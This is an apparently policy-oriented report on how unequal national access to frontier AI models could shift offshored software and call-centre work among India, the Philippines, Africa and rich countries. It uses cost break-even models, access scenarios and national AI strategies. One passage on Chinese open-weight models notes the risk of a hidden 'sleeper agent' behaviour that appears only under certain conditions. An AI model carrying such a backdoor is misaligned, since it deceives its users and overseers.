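The pandemic and interest rates probably explain much of the timing of the slowdown in India's software exports. Companies bought a lot of technology when their customers and staff moved online, and exports grew by about 18% in 2022–23. Meanwhile, the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in 2023, which made new projects more expensive for clients to finance. Export growth dropped to 2.8% in 2023–24, then recovered to 7.3% and 8.2%. It should have kept falling as AI models improved if AI had been the main cause of the slowdown.

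Weak demand continues to affect the large suppliers. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) attributes this to economic uncertainty, geopolitical tension and pressure from AI on prices. Clients still sign large contracts, many of which are meant to cut costs, but they have held back on smaller projects that can wait (Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026)). A supplier's accounts don't show whether a client postponed a project because it was short of money or did the project with an AI agent.

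American visa policy, by contrast, encourages offshoring. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, which could exceed the employee's yearly pay. TCS has had to use more subcontractors in the United States, partly because of tougher visa policy. Other suppliers could respond by doing more of the work in India, as some did after the United States tightened its rules in 1993. Indian suppliers' work at clients' premises fell from $19.0 billion to $18.4 billion in 2025–26, while their off-site work grew by 9%. But the share of off-site work had been rising for a decade before the fee, and the fee applied for only about half of that year.

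In the same month, Senator Bernie Moreno introduced a bill that would put a 25% tax on American companies' payments to foreign suppliers. Such a bill can make clients delay contracts before Congress votes on it. However, India's exports to the United States grew by 10.5% in 2025–26, about twice as fast as its exports to everywhere else, so any delays did not stop growth that year.

The ten largest Indian suppliers' revenue grew by about 8% in rupees but only 3.6% in dollars, because the rupee lost value against the dollar. Most clients pay in dollars, so the dollar figure better reflects their spending. The rupee figure matters more to Indian employees paid in rupees.

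### Is AI reducing offshored work?

AI is reducing the number of people that suppliers need for a given amount of work, and it has almost certainly reduced demand for some freelance writing and translation. The total value of the work that India and the Philippines export has not yet fallen, but it is much harder to know whether they would have exported more without AI. The Philippine industry's new forecast is at least 360,000 jobs below its old target, but the new forecast reflects competition as well as AI, and the old target may have been too ambitious.

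A better test would link each client company's use of AI to what it spends on foreign suppliers, then compare companies that adopted AI early with similar companies that adopted it late. Interviews with suppliers can't replace this, because their executives have reason to reassure investors about demand and to blame AI instead of their own mistakes when revenue disappoints.

Continued growth doesn't prove that AI is harmless either, because outsourcing contracts run for years and Gartner's account suggests that most clients have not yet asked for a new price. If renewals spread the 25–30% discounts across the industry, suppliers will need 33% to 43% more work to keep their revenue from falling. The early freelance results may therefore be a better guide to tasks that an agent can finish alone, and the export figures to work that still needs a team.

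### Can any of the change be traced to unequal access?

There is no evidence that unequal national access to frontier AI has caused any of the changes in outsourced work. The main trends began before governments restricted anyone's use of frontier models in 2026. The large Indian suppliers' share of exports has been falling since 2018, clients were already renegotiating prices in 2025, and freelance translators lost work to a chatbot that most of them could use themselves.

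Sales also did not fall noticeably after the June suspension. India's exports of all services, including travel and transport, were 13.7% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier and 7.2% higher in September (Webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026)). The four largest suppliers' revenue was flat or slightly up in the same quarter. Contracts respond slowly, so these figures rule out only a sudden, large loss of business. Some clients may have quietly decided to place their next contract elsewhere.

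Figures like these would also fail to show a modest effect in future. India's business process outsourcing grew by 11% one year and by less than 1% the next while its suppliers had access to the same commercial models. If a cut-off moved 5% of a country's contracts elsewhere, the change could easily look like an ordinary bad year. The growth of capability centres would make the effect even harder to identify, because a rule that restricted local suppliers but spared American-owned offices would speed up the existing shift towards those offices.

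The new prices show why access could matter at the next renewal. At TCS's average margin, a $100 contract costs the company about $76 to fulfil. If a rival with good AI offers the same work for $70, TCS can match that price without a loss only by cutting its own costs, and it would need a comparable model to do so. Before clients expected these discounts, a supplier without the best tools would have earned a smaller profit on the contract. Now it could have to give up the client or take a $6 loss on work that used to bring in $100. An open-weight model might save enough to keep the contract, since the supplier in this example needs to cut its costs by only about 8% to break even.

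## Which countries would gain or lose work under each access regime?

A supplier with a weaker model can keep a contract if its wages are low enough to make up the difference. How low they must be depends on the prices of people and agents and on how much of the work agents can do. In this example, which uses invented prices, an hour's work costs $70 from an onshore team (one in the client's country) and $26 from an offshore team, including the cost of coordinating at a distance. An agent does the same work for $2 wherever its user is.

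### The break-even point

If agents do 80% of the onshore team's work at $2 an hour and people do the rest at $70, the average cost is $15.60 an hour. The offshore team has no agents, so it still charges $26 and loses the contract.

Let *W* be the hourly cost of an onshore worker, *w* that of an offshore worker and *a* the price of an agent. If people do a share *h* of the work onshore and a share *k* offshore, the two teams cost the same when:

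*k* = *h* × (*W* − *a*) / (*w* − *a*)

With the prices above, the fraction is 68/24, or about 2.8, so the offshore team can leave 2.8 times as much of the work to people as the onshore team does and still match its cost. If only the onshore team has agents, *k* is 100%, and the work moves onshore once agents there do more than 65% of it. If onshore agents do 80% of the work, people offshore can do up to 57%, so a weaker model there needs to do only 43%.

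| Prices | Onshore agents' share at which an offshore team without agents loses the work | Share a weaker offshore model must do if onshore agents do 80% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 65% | 43% |
| Onshore worker costs $100 | 76% | 18% |
| Offshore worker costs $15 | 81% | None |
| Offshore worker costs $40 | 44% | 64% |
| Offshore worker costs $60 | 15% | 77% |
| Agent costs $13 | 77% | 12% |

Expensive AI agents favour low-wage countries. If an agent cost as much as an offshore worker, an onshore team could never become cheaper than an offshore one, however much of its work agents did.

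Offshore work can stay competitive with a weaker model, but the allowable gap shrinks as agents improve. The offshore model can be 37 percentage points behind when onshore agents do 80% of the work, but only 9 points behind when they do 95%.

As in the claims example, coordination costs could bring work back onshore even under equal access. Suppose $6 of the offshore team's $26 pays for managing the contract, and this cost stays the same however much of the work agents do. If both teams have the same agents, the onshore team becomes cheaper once agents do more than 88% of the work.

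### Open access, tiers and cut-offs

Suppose that before agents, people offshore did all 1,000 hours of work a client needed. Now suppose onshore agents can do 80% of that work, and coordination costs fall with the offshore team's hours.

| Access for the offshore team | Share its agents do | Onshore cost per hour's work | Offshore cost per hour's work | Hours left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
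| Open | 80% | $15.60 | $6.80 | 200 offshore |
| Mild tier | 60% | $15.60 | $11.60 | 400 offshore |
| Severe tier | 35% | $15.60 | $17.60 | 200 onshore |
| Cut-off with no substitute | 0% | $15.60 | $26.00 | 200 onshore |

Open access would preserve all 1,000 hours only if clients bought five times as much work after the price fell to about a quarter of its original level. A mild tier would leave people offshore twice as many hours as open access because the weaker agents need more help, but clients may buy less work at the higher price.

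Most estimates put open-weight models three to eight months behind the frontier, which looks like a mild tier. If agents took over another 15 percentage points of the work each year, a model eight months old would be 10 points behind, well within the 37-point gap that the offshore team can tolerate. Once onshore agents did 95% of the work, a 10-point gap would be slightly too large.

These margins apply only to competition with an expensive onshore team. Manila would have no margin over Bangalore if wages were the same in both cities but Bangalore had the best model and Manila a weaker one. An hour's work would cost $9.20 in Manila, with agents doing 70% of it, and $6.80 in Bangalore, with agents doing 80%. The 26% saving is about as large as the discounts that Indian suppliers' clients already demand. Restricting one offshoring country's access could therefore move work that the same restriction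 on all of them would not.

### Whom each kind of limit reaches

The four kinds of limit described earlier would affect different workers. The table assumes four hypothetical American rules: a ban on use in India, a ban on use by foreign nationals, a ban on use by Indian-owned companies, and a list of approved organisations that includes large American companies.

| Worker | Location | Nationality | Ownership | Approved list |
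|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer at an Indian supplier in Bangalore | Loses access | Loses access | Loses access | Depends on the supplier |
| Indian engineer at an American bank's Bangalore office | Loses access | Loses access | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Indian engineer on a visa at the bank's Ohio office | Keeps it | Loses access | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| American freelancer in Ohio | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Probably loses access |

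Limiting AI access by location moves work between countries most directly. Limiting it by ownership would mostly speed up the existing shift of work from Indian suppliers to American-owned capability centres in the same cities.

A limit by nationality also hurts the country that imposes it. Indian nationals received 71% of the nearly 400,000 H-1B approvals in 2024, including renewals, and Chinese nationals received 11.7%, according to Outlook Business' *Trump's $100K H-1B Fee*. If foreign nationals barred from using agents did a fifth of the onshore team's work, the team's average cost would rise from $15.60 to about $26.50, slightly more than that of an offshore team with no agents. But an employer would more likely give the work to American colleagues than send it offshore, so some visa holders would lose their jobs without any work leaving the country.

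Approved lists favour large organisations, which have lawyers and contacts in Washington. Approval for one model may not extend to the next. The news site The Wire reported that India had just joined the countries with access to Mythos Preview when the June order barred Indians from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Indian and Philippine exporters

India has more to lose from a cut-off than the Philippines, because more of its exports are software. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, Indian Institute of Technology Madras, 2026) separates work that cheap, "good-enough" AI can do, such as routine support calls and bookkeeping, from work that needs a frontier model, such as advanced legal research and medical scan analysis. The examples were chosen to illustrate the argument, so they show that the distinction exists but not how many jobs are in each group.

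A Manila call centre that lost access to American models could run its routine calls on a less capable one. Its bigger problem is that its American client can automate those calls itself. Ravindran and colleagues put the full cost of an Indian call-centre worker at 8 to 20 rupees a minute and that of a managed voice agent at 4 to 9 rupees. They describe the worker as four to five times as expensive, but the midpoints of their ranges differ only about twofold. The figures come from industry pricing guides, some of them from companies that sell voice agents. If an agent costs half as much as an offshore worker, the $13 case in the first table applies, in which an offshore team without agents keeps the work until onshore agents do 77% of it.

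The same paper cites two Gartner forecasts with opposite implications for call centres. Gartner expects AI agents to resolve 80% of common customer-service problems without a person by 2029. It also expects the price of resolving a problem with AI to exceed $3 by 2030, more than it costs with many offshore workers, because data centres will become more expensive and AI vendors will stop subsidising prices. If both forecasts are right, American clients will be able to automate most calls but may find offshore workers cheaper.

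Software exporters face more pressure, even with access to the best models. The day before the June order, Business Today reported that Sumit Pokharna, an analyst at Kotak Securities, thought Fable 5 could reduce Indian suppliers' billed hours and prices, especially for building and maintaining applications. He expected productivity to rise much faster in software than in other work. A cut-off would add to the pressure, because Indian companies would lose the best agents in the field where agents' share of the work was rising fastest. They would still have the wage advantage in the example, so how much work they lost would depend mainly on how good the open-weight coding models were at the time.

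### African countries trying to enter the trade

Cheng notes that Kenya is launching a policy to attract a million outsourcing jobs in five years, and that Rwanda set out in 2013 to become the "Singapore of Africa" by building internet infrastructure for foreign firms. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), outsourcing companies that moderate content and label data for AI systems already operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. They mostly serve Western technology companies, which are drawn more by low wages than by particular skills.

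Lower wages give these countries more time. In the first table, a team that costs $15 an hour and has no agents keeps the work until onshore agents do 81% of it. But new suppliers often cost more to coordinate, and they lack the contracts that protect Manila and Bangalore. A client that has never sent work to Nairobi can give the job to an agent without ending anyone's contract. Kenya's losses would mostly be contracts it never won, which export figures would not show.

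Frontier access matters less for the rest of these economies. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) estimates that fixed-rule workflows account for more than half of the tasks exposed to automation in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. Ordinary software can do much of this work, so a country cut off from frontier models could still automate it and benefit.

### Professionals in the United States

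A cut-off would bring American professionals only part of the work that people abroad lost, because agents would do the rest. The Indian and Philippine outsourcing industries employed fewer than seven million people in 2022. If all of their work moved to the countries that buy it and agents did 80%, those countries would gain about 1.4 million jobs, only some of them in the United States.

American professionals have far more at stake in how AI agents affect work that was never offshored than in the return of offshored work. Office and knowledge work accounts for 61% of US employment, roughly 100 million people. If agents did 80% of the work of 2% of them and demand did not grow, 1.6 million jobs would disappear, more than the cut-off could bring back.

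### Other rich countries without a frontier developer

Firms in London, Berlin or Sydney may have the most to lose from a small gap in AI access, because their wages aren't low enough to offset it. If a London software team costs $60 an hour, an American one costs $70, and AI agents do 80% of the American team's work, the London team's agents must do about 77% to match the American team's cost. An office in Bangalore, where wages are lower, could match it with agents 37 points behind.

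Licensing and data rules protect some of these firms. A British client with a case in an English court generally needs a lawyer qualified there, even if lawyers in New York have better AI models. According to Ravindran and colleagues, Indian law requires a person to sign a company's statutory audit, even if software did the bookkeeping. If a licensed local professional has to do 10% of the work, only the other 90% can go to an AI agent or another country. Software work has almost no such protection, so a cut-off from frontier AI would probably affect London's programmers before its barristers.

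Licensing can also slow the return of work from offshore. Björkegren mentions a proposed New York law that would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally comes from licensed professionals. If a similar rule limited agents in New York to half of the work in the example, an hour's work would cost $36 there, and an offshore team using no agents would prepare files for the same professionals for less.

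Data rules work differently because they restrict both people and models. European Union law, for example, limits transfers of personal data to countries outside the bloc unless their protection is adequate or the firms add safeguards. This can keep a German client's records from both an offshore office and an AI agent on a foreign server. A German accounting firm could win work because of the rule but still need a model that runs in Europe.

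Open access can also reduce employment and national income when local services use foreign agents. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country whose exporters and local services both buy these agents. An accounting firm with agents serves more clients per paid hour, but part of what its clients pay now goes abroad, and the firm has no exports to offset this. If wages have already fallen as low as workers will accept, further use of agents in local services lowers national income because some people stop working.

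Output adjusted for price changes can fall too, depending on how the agent's supplier and the buyer share the saving. Based on Brazil's national accounts, further use of agents in local services reduces this output if the supplier takes more than about 15% of the saving. In the earlier example, that means an agent price of about $12, compared with a running cost of $2. The threshold is higher for exporters, at about 66%, because they can sell more and earn the foreign currency to pay for the agents. These thresholds would differ in Germany or Australia, and consumers could still gain if agents made services cheap enough.

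### Exposure in 141 countries

In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate how exposed whole countries are to frontier AI. They average International Labour Organization scores for how far AI could do the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the share of a country's workers in each of 40 occupational groups. A country with half its workers in jobs scoring 0.1 and half in jobs scoring 0.5 would score 0.3.

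Luxembourg, with its large finance industry, has the highest exposure score at 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, has the lowest at 0.14. The Netherlands (0.339), the United Kingdom (0.329) and the United States (0.323) are near the top. The Philippines scores 0.252, India 0.217 and Kenya 0.199. Women are more exposed than men in 91% of the countries, and the gap is wide in the Philippines, where women score 0.296 and men 0.221. In India, men are more exposed.

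A high score means AI could change a lot of work, for better or worse, and Murugan and colleagues do not use it to forecast job losses. The score also adds little to simpler measures. The share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation in scores, and after accounting for that share and national income, the score barely improves predictions of how much a country uses AI. The method treats an accountant in Manila and one in Amsterdam as equally exposed, and it leaves out China, Canada and Saudi Arabia for lack of suitable data.

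The scores are a poor guide to who would lose exports. India's score is low because only 14% of its workers have office or knowledge jobs, while 35% work in agriculture. A few million software and call-centre workers hardly affect an average over the whole workforce, although their industry's exports are worth about 5% of GDP.

Exposure can also cross borders through remittances, the money that migrants send home. Tajikistan's own score is only 0.222, but in 2024 it received remittances worth 47.9% of its GDP. In 2021, the latest year with a breakdown by country, 79% of its remittances came from Russia, which scores 0.298. Counting remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300. The same adjustment raises the scores of 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP. But it uses the host country's average exposure. A Tajik builder in Moscow is less exposed than a bank clerk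 there, so the adjustment probably overstates the risk for countries whose migrants do manual work.

A limit by nationality could also reduce incomes in other countries, even if no work moved. If an Indian engineer in Ohio lost a job because American rules barred foreigners from using the best AI agents, the engineer's family in India would lose income too.

### Four scenarios for middle powers

The number of these losses depends on how fast AI improves and how large the frontier premium is. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) combines these factors into four scenarios for middle powers, which are countries with sizeable economies or influence but no frontier developer.

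Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large premium. One company or a few have systems that others can't copy, and the US government has the means and the motive to restrict them. Allies might get tiered access, particularly for their government agencies, while the public would have very little. A ministry in an allied country might then have the best model while the country's accounting and software firms did not. In the earlier example, if onshore agents did 95% of the work, a low-wage team would be left with a margin of 9 points and a London team with less than 1 point, and both would probably lose contracts.

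The Transform or Die scenario fits fast progress and a small premium. Everyone could buy nearly the best agents, so Bangalore would keep its cost advantage, but people would do only 50 of every 1,000 hours of work. Offshoring would continue but employ very few people. Under Tiered Access, with slower progress and a large premium, a low-wage exporter using a model that does half of the work could compete with onshore agents that do 80%, but London could not. Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress and a small premium, where ordinary differences in wages and management would matter most.

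Winter-Levy warns that the two variables are connected, since heavy spending on compute could both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. If so, the worst combination for exporters is more likely than if the variables were independent.

### Does AI close the export route to development?

Poor countries have often grown rich by exporting. South Korea's income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020 as it moved from textiles to heavy industry and then electronics. Cheng argues that exporting also taught workers skills, which they learned from demanding foreign customers and then took to other employers or used to start businesses. As factories came to need fewer workers and more capital, countries such as Kenya turned to digital services, where people working remotely for foreign companies can earn two to four times a factory wage. If AI agents take the simplest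 of these jobs, new exporters lose both the income and the training. Without a share of the AI industry, their governments also have little to tax to help the people affected.

Björkegren offers reasons for more optimism. Where professionals are scarce, an agent may do work that nobody was doing. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, and 90% of Kenyans resolve disputes outside the formal courts. A small manufacturer that could never pay for industrial engineers or an advertising team might use an agent for both. Poorer countries also have fewer professional rules that could block such uses, though patients there have fewer remedies when an AI gives bad medical advice.

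Forethought, a research group, also expects large gains outside the United States, because most of the other inputs that AI needs to be productive are in other countries. Most of the value AI adds should therefore appear there too, provided those countries have access. This argument is stronger for countries with many of those inputs, such as Germany, than for countries with few, such as Burundi. Björkegren himself doubts that millions of data scientists would do much for small farms, because other things hold farming back. The trial in Kenya supports that caution, since an AI adviser made no difference to small businesses on average.

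In the simulations in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, cheaper imported AI expands formal employment if AI complements formal workers, and weakens demand for those workers if AI substitutes for them. Rural nurses are closer to the first case, and call-centre agents to the second.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of the economy. Better medical advice makes Kenyans healthier, but it doesn't earn the foreign currency that pays for fuel, medicines and the AI itself. Levy Yeyati similarly argues, formally, that agents in local services add to the import bill, which exports have to cover. A country could gain cheap expertise and still find it harder to pay for imports because its service exports had stopped growing.

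Unequal access would do more damage to countries' exports of knowledge work than to their use of AI for cheap expertise at home. Last year's open-weight model may be good enough to help a nurse in a clinic if it works in the local language. But a Nairobi software company has to match what its client could get from a competitor, and that standard rises with every new frontier model.

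## How do countries without frontier developers respond?

Many governments were already paying for domestic AI when the June suspension showed how quickly Washington could withdraw American models. Since then they have announced further spending on models, data centres and chips. An outsourcing company needs only a model about as good as the one its foreign competitors use, in time for its next contract.

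### National models

The Indian government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees, then about $1.25 billion, according to TechRepublic. By July 2026 the mission was supporting 20 proposals for domestic models, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). One of these models, from Sarvam AI, has 105 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The mission had also granted 237 projects 9.3 million hours of chip time, which a developer training on 100,000 chips would use up in less than four days. The government launched Chariot-1, another family of domestic models, on 26 November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

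In July, India's cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for semiconductors, twelve times the budget of its AI mission, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). TechRepublic considers hardware the hardest gap to close. But chip factories take years to build, so they won't help an Indian software company at its next contract renewal.

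National models have some advantages of their own. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* mentions local languages, links to national data systems and governments' trust in domestic firms to handle sensitive work. These matter more to a ministry in Delhi than to a supplier in Bangalore that works in English for American clients.

Japan has a National Foundation Model Initiative with support from SoftBank, Sony and Honda, Germany plans an open model, and Saudi Arabia has founded an AI company called HUMAIN. All three efforts began before the June suspension. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, lists these efforts and reports that the taskforce rejected a "BritGPT" as poor value for taxpayers. Britain now invests in start-ups instead, through the £500 million UK Sovereign AI Fund.

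### A shared frontier project

European governments have gone furthest in pooling money. In July the European Union invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In September, 19 member states launched an industrial AI programme worth over €10 billion (Krempl, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, 2026). In November the EU was considering a €50 billion fund to reduce its reliance on American and Chinese technology (Stanciuc, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, 2026).

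The closest thing to a joint frontier developer is EFAI, a non-profit laboratory with seven participating countries that France announced on 2 December in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years and governments will provide computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of work.

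Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a serious allied attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to limit political opposition, such as cheaper electricity for industry | $80 billion |
| About 3,000 staff, including payments for the shares they give up | $65 billion |
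| Temporary computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the early research | $3 billion |

Leicht expects only the order of magnitude of these rough guesses to be right, but at that rate the project would spend EFAI's initial billion euros in three or four days.

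Securing American cooperation may be harder than raising the money. The project would need American chips, and probably American coding agents at first, so Washington could stop it early. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because Japan, South Korea and Britain have more to lose from a quarrel with the United States. Each member would commit money it could not reclaim. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that starting six months later would cost at least another $100 billion, and that the project probably won't happen. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but argues that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology.

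### Does self-sufficiency lead to decline?

Leicht thinks most countries would do themselves lasting harm by trying to replace American models. A domestic developer can't match them in an open market, so the government first tells public offices to buy the domestic model and later puts up barriers against foreign ones. Firms that must use the weaker model become less competitive, much as they do when energy is expensive, and they ask for protection too. The longer this continues, the more painful it is to reopen the market. The country still grows richer, but its exports buy a shrinking share of what the rest of the world produces.

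South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later reopened successfully. Leicht attributes their success to growing faster than the rest of the world, which today's ageing middle powers are unlikely to do. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers should instead compete on how well their governments and firms use frontier AI.

Protection would fail even sooner for countries that export knowledge work. The Philippines could require a bank in Manila to use a Philippine model, but it couldn't require an insurer in Ohio to pay more for claims processed with one.

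The decline Leicht describes depends on governments forcing firms to use the domestic model. A government could instead fund one without requiring firms to use it. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht accepts a limited version of this, in which European allies keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a joint fallback in case of a complete cut-off. For lesser risks, such as price rises and shortages, Leicht recommends contracts with several foreign suppliers.

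*Against Comparative Advantage* makes a stronger case for sovereign models, though it still puts access to American AI first. It argues that a good domestic alternative would be available in an emergency and would otherwise limit what American companies could charge. The essay compares critics of such models to the World Bank, which concluded in 1969 that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The Korean steelmaker POSCO went ahead anyway, and by 1985 it had lower costs than Japan's Nippon Steel.

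But POSCO had Japanese money and technology, and steelmaking changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up over more than a decade. A national AI developer would have to catch up with a frontier that moves every few months, and its suppliers might refuse to help.

### The supercomputer India could not buy

India has already had to work around such a refusal. In the mid-1980s it tried to buy an American supercomputer, the Cray X-MP/24, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The US government feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, so it offered a smaller model with one processor instead of two, for weather forecasting only. India accepted, and the machine went to New Delhi. The arrangement was an early example of the tiered access now applied to AI models.

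In 1988, the Indian government also founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years and about 300 million rupees, roughly $20 million, to build an Indian alternative. The institute produced the PARAM 8000 on schedule in 1991. The largest version had a theoretical peak speed of about a billion calculations a second, roughly twice that of the Cray that India had wanted. Real programs ran well below that speed because they had to divide their work among many small processors.

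The refusal clearly sped up Indian work on supercomputers, but that work had already begun. Another government laboratory had built a small parallel computer in 1986. India also still depended on foreign suppliers, since the PARAM ran on chips from the British company Inmos. The engineers succeeded by linking many chips that they could buy freely. A country that wanted to train a frontier model today would have a harder time, because the best chips for the job are American and the US government already controls their export.

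India also lost about five years. In 1991 Cray introduced a machine whose peak speed was sixteen times that of the largest PARAM 8000. The United States loosened its controls on supercomputer sales during the 1990s, but the end of the Cold War and the spread of fast, cheap chips could explain that even if the PARAM had no effect.

The delay did little harm to Indian software exports, because programmers needed ordinary computers like their clients', and they could import these freely from 1992. But programmers use frontier models all day. If Indian suppliers had to wait five years for an equivalent, most of their present contracts would expire first.

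### Making do with open-weight models

A company in Manila can adopt an open-weight model now, without waiting for its government, and pay only to run it. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that middle powers should together build an open model one or two steps behind the frontier. It expects most of the profit from AI to go to hardware makers and to firms that put models to work, so the shared model would only have to be good enough to keep the leading developers competing.

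Leicht objects that such a model is either inadequate or unnecessary. If Washington restricts the best models, followers can no longer learn from them, and a second-best model may not be good enough. If Washington doesn't restrict them, firms can import them.

This leaves out short or partial restrictions, like most of those in 2026. A firm that lost access to its model for three weeks would benefit from a slightly worse substitute. Because low wages can make up for a weaker model, a near-frontier open model might also be enough for an Indian exporter competing with American firms, though not for a British one.

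Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is a problem for some uses. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that a model could contain a hidden "sleeper agent", a harmful behaviour that appears only in certain conditions, and that nobody can yet reliably rule this out. This risk matters most in defence. A claims office is more likely to have a client that won't let a Chinese model handle its records. The London think tank Chatham House says that relying on other countries' open models may still be a form of dependence. A firm can keep the copy it has, but it has no control over whether a foreign developer publishes the next one.

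### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht recommends a trade. American developers are short of computing power, and other countries can offer sites, electricity and quick permits. In return, a country would ask for access to the same models as the American commercial market, at the same time. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that about one gigawatt of capacity, ready within one to two years, would be a good basis for such a deal.

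*Cut Off*, by Leicht, explains how a deal to host a developer's data centre in return for access to its AI would hold. If the developer stopped supplying the country, its data centre would lose power. If Washington ordered a restriction, the companies that had paid for the data centre would have a strong reason to lobby for an exemption. Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which tends to bring other disputes into the talks. For example, a technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after American negotiators raised food safety standards.

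Leicht's figures for the allied project imply about $50 billion per gigawatt, chips included, but the American company would normally pay that. The host's main cost would be discounting the electricity. A one-gigawatt site running constantly uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $175 million a year, less than half a per cent of what the Philippine outsourcing industry earned in 2025. That would be a modest price for the guarantee, if it worked. The grid would still have to supply the power, and households might object to subsidising it.

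No deal has tested the idea yet. The agreements that brought data centres to the United Arab Emirates and Norway contain no guarantee of access to models. According to Leicht, the Emirates struggled even to get permission to import the chips. The United States eased its chip controls for the country in July 2026, which gives it more computing power but no right to the newest models.

Leicht acknowledges that a promise of equal treatment would also have made no difference in June, because American customers lost Fable 5 too. Such a promise would protect Manila only if American firms kept a model that Philippine firms lost. A data centre would not be enough to secure access to the models that Washington considers most dangerous. Leicht expects that access to depend on shared security standards, including checks for ties to China.

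The US chip rule of November favours this kind of deal in Malaysia or Indonesia, since it exempts American-owned data centres there, but not local ones, from the new licences. Chatham House describes a version in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. The country would then have little to bargain with if the terms changed.

### Scarce parts of the supply chain

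A few countries make things that American AI companies can't do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea leads in making the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japan makes other essential equipment. Winter-Levy considers such a position valuable to middle powers in almost every scenario, and most valuable when AI threatens them most.

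Using leverage is risky, because the United States could retaliate in trade or defence. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a country has leverage only if it can withstand such retaliation, which few middle powers could do alone. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, describes Judith Dada's proposal that countries bargain together, published in the Economist after the June suspension. Under her plan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would contribute their chip industries, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise.

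Leicht would use the same threat more narrowly, to keep American chips flowing to an allied frontier project. The threat would put pressure on Nvidia as well as Washington, since Nvidia needs these supplies to make its chips and has influence with the administration. But a country that uses its leverage to get chips for its own project can't also use it to get access to American models.

India and the Philippines control none of these bottlenecks. They would benefit from a joint bargain only if the countries making it let them in, and firms in some of those countries compete with Indian and Philippine firms for software and accounting contracts.

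## Does unequal access help or hinder international agreements on AI?

Countries that want access to frontier models can agree to international safety rules in return. They might promise, for example, to test powerful models before release, report serious incidents, or guard model weights against theft. Such rules work better when more countries follow them, since a criminal can launch a cyberattack from any country that ignores them. The United States and China could make access to their models conditional on accepting the rules.

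*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries might need a reward for following common AI standards. All countries may gain from such standards, but each can gain a little more by ignoring them while the others comply. Making access to AI depend on compliance would give countries another reason to comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that sharing AI technology could attract countries far from the frontier to an agreement.

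Withholding access could instead make agreements harder to reach. A government that can't buy the best models may build its own, buy from a rival power, or conclude that the safety rules exist to protect the companies already in the lead. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that national security restrictions will make developing economies more reluctant to rely on American models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions critics who fear that government limits on AI development would mainly protect the leading firms' profits. That suspicion would be stronger in India or the Philippines, where all the protected firms would be foreign.

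### When does a country join?

Whether a country joins an agreement depends on how four things compare. It joins if:

*S* + *pB* > *R*

*S* is the safety the country gains by joining. This can be small, since a country benefits from other countries' precautions whether or not it signs. *B* is the value of the promised access, *p* is the chance that the supplier keeps the promise, and *R* is the value of the country's best alternative, such as using Chinese open-weight models without signing. If *S* is 2, *B* is 10 and *R* is 8, in arbitrary units, joining is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 0.6.

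| Invented case | *S* | *B* | *p* | *R* | Value of joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted supplier | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 10 | Joins |
| After a sudden cut-off | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 7 | Stays out |
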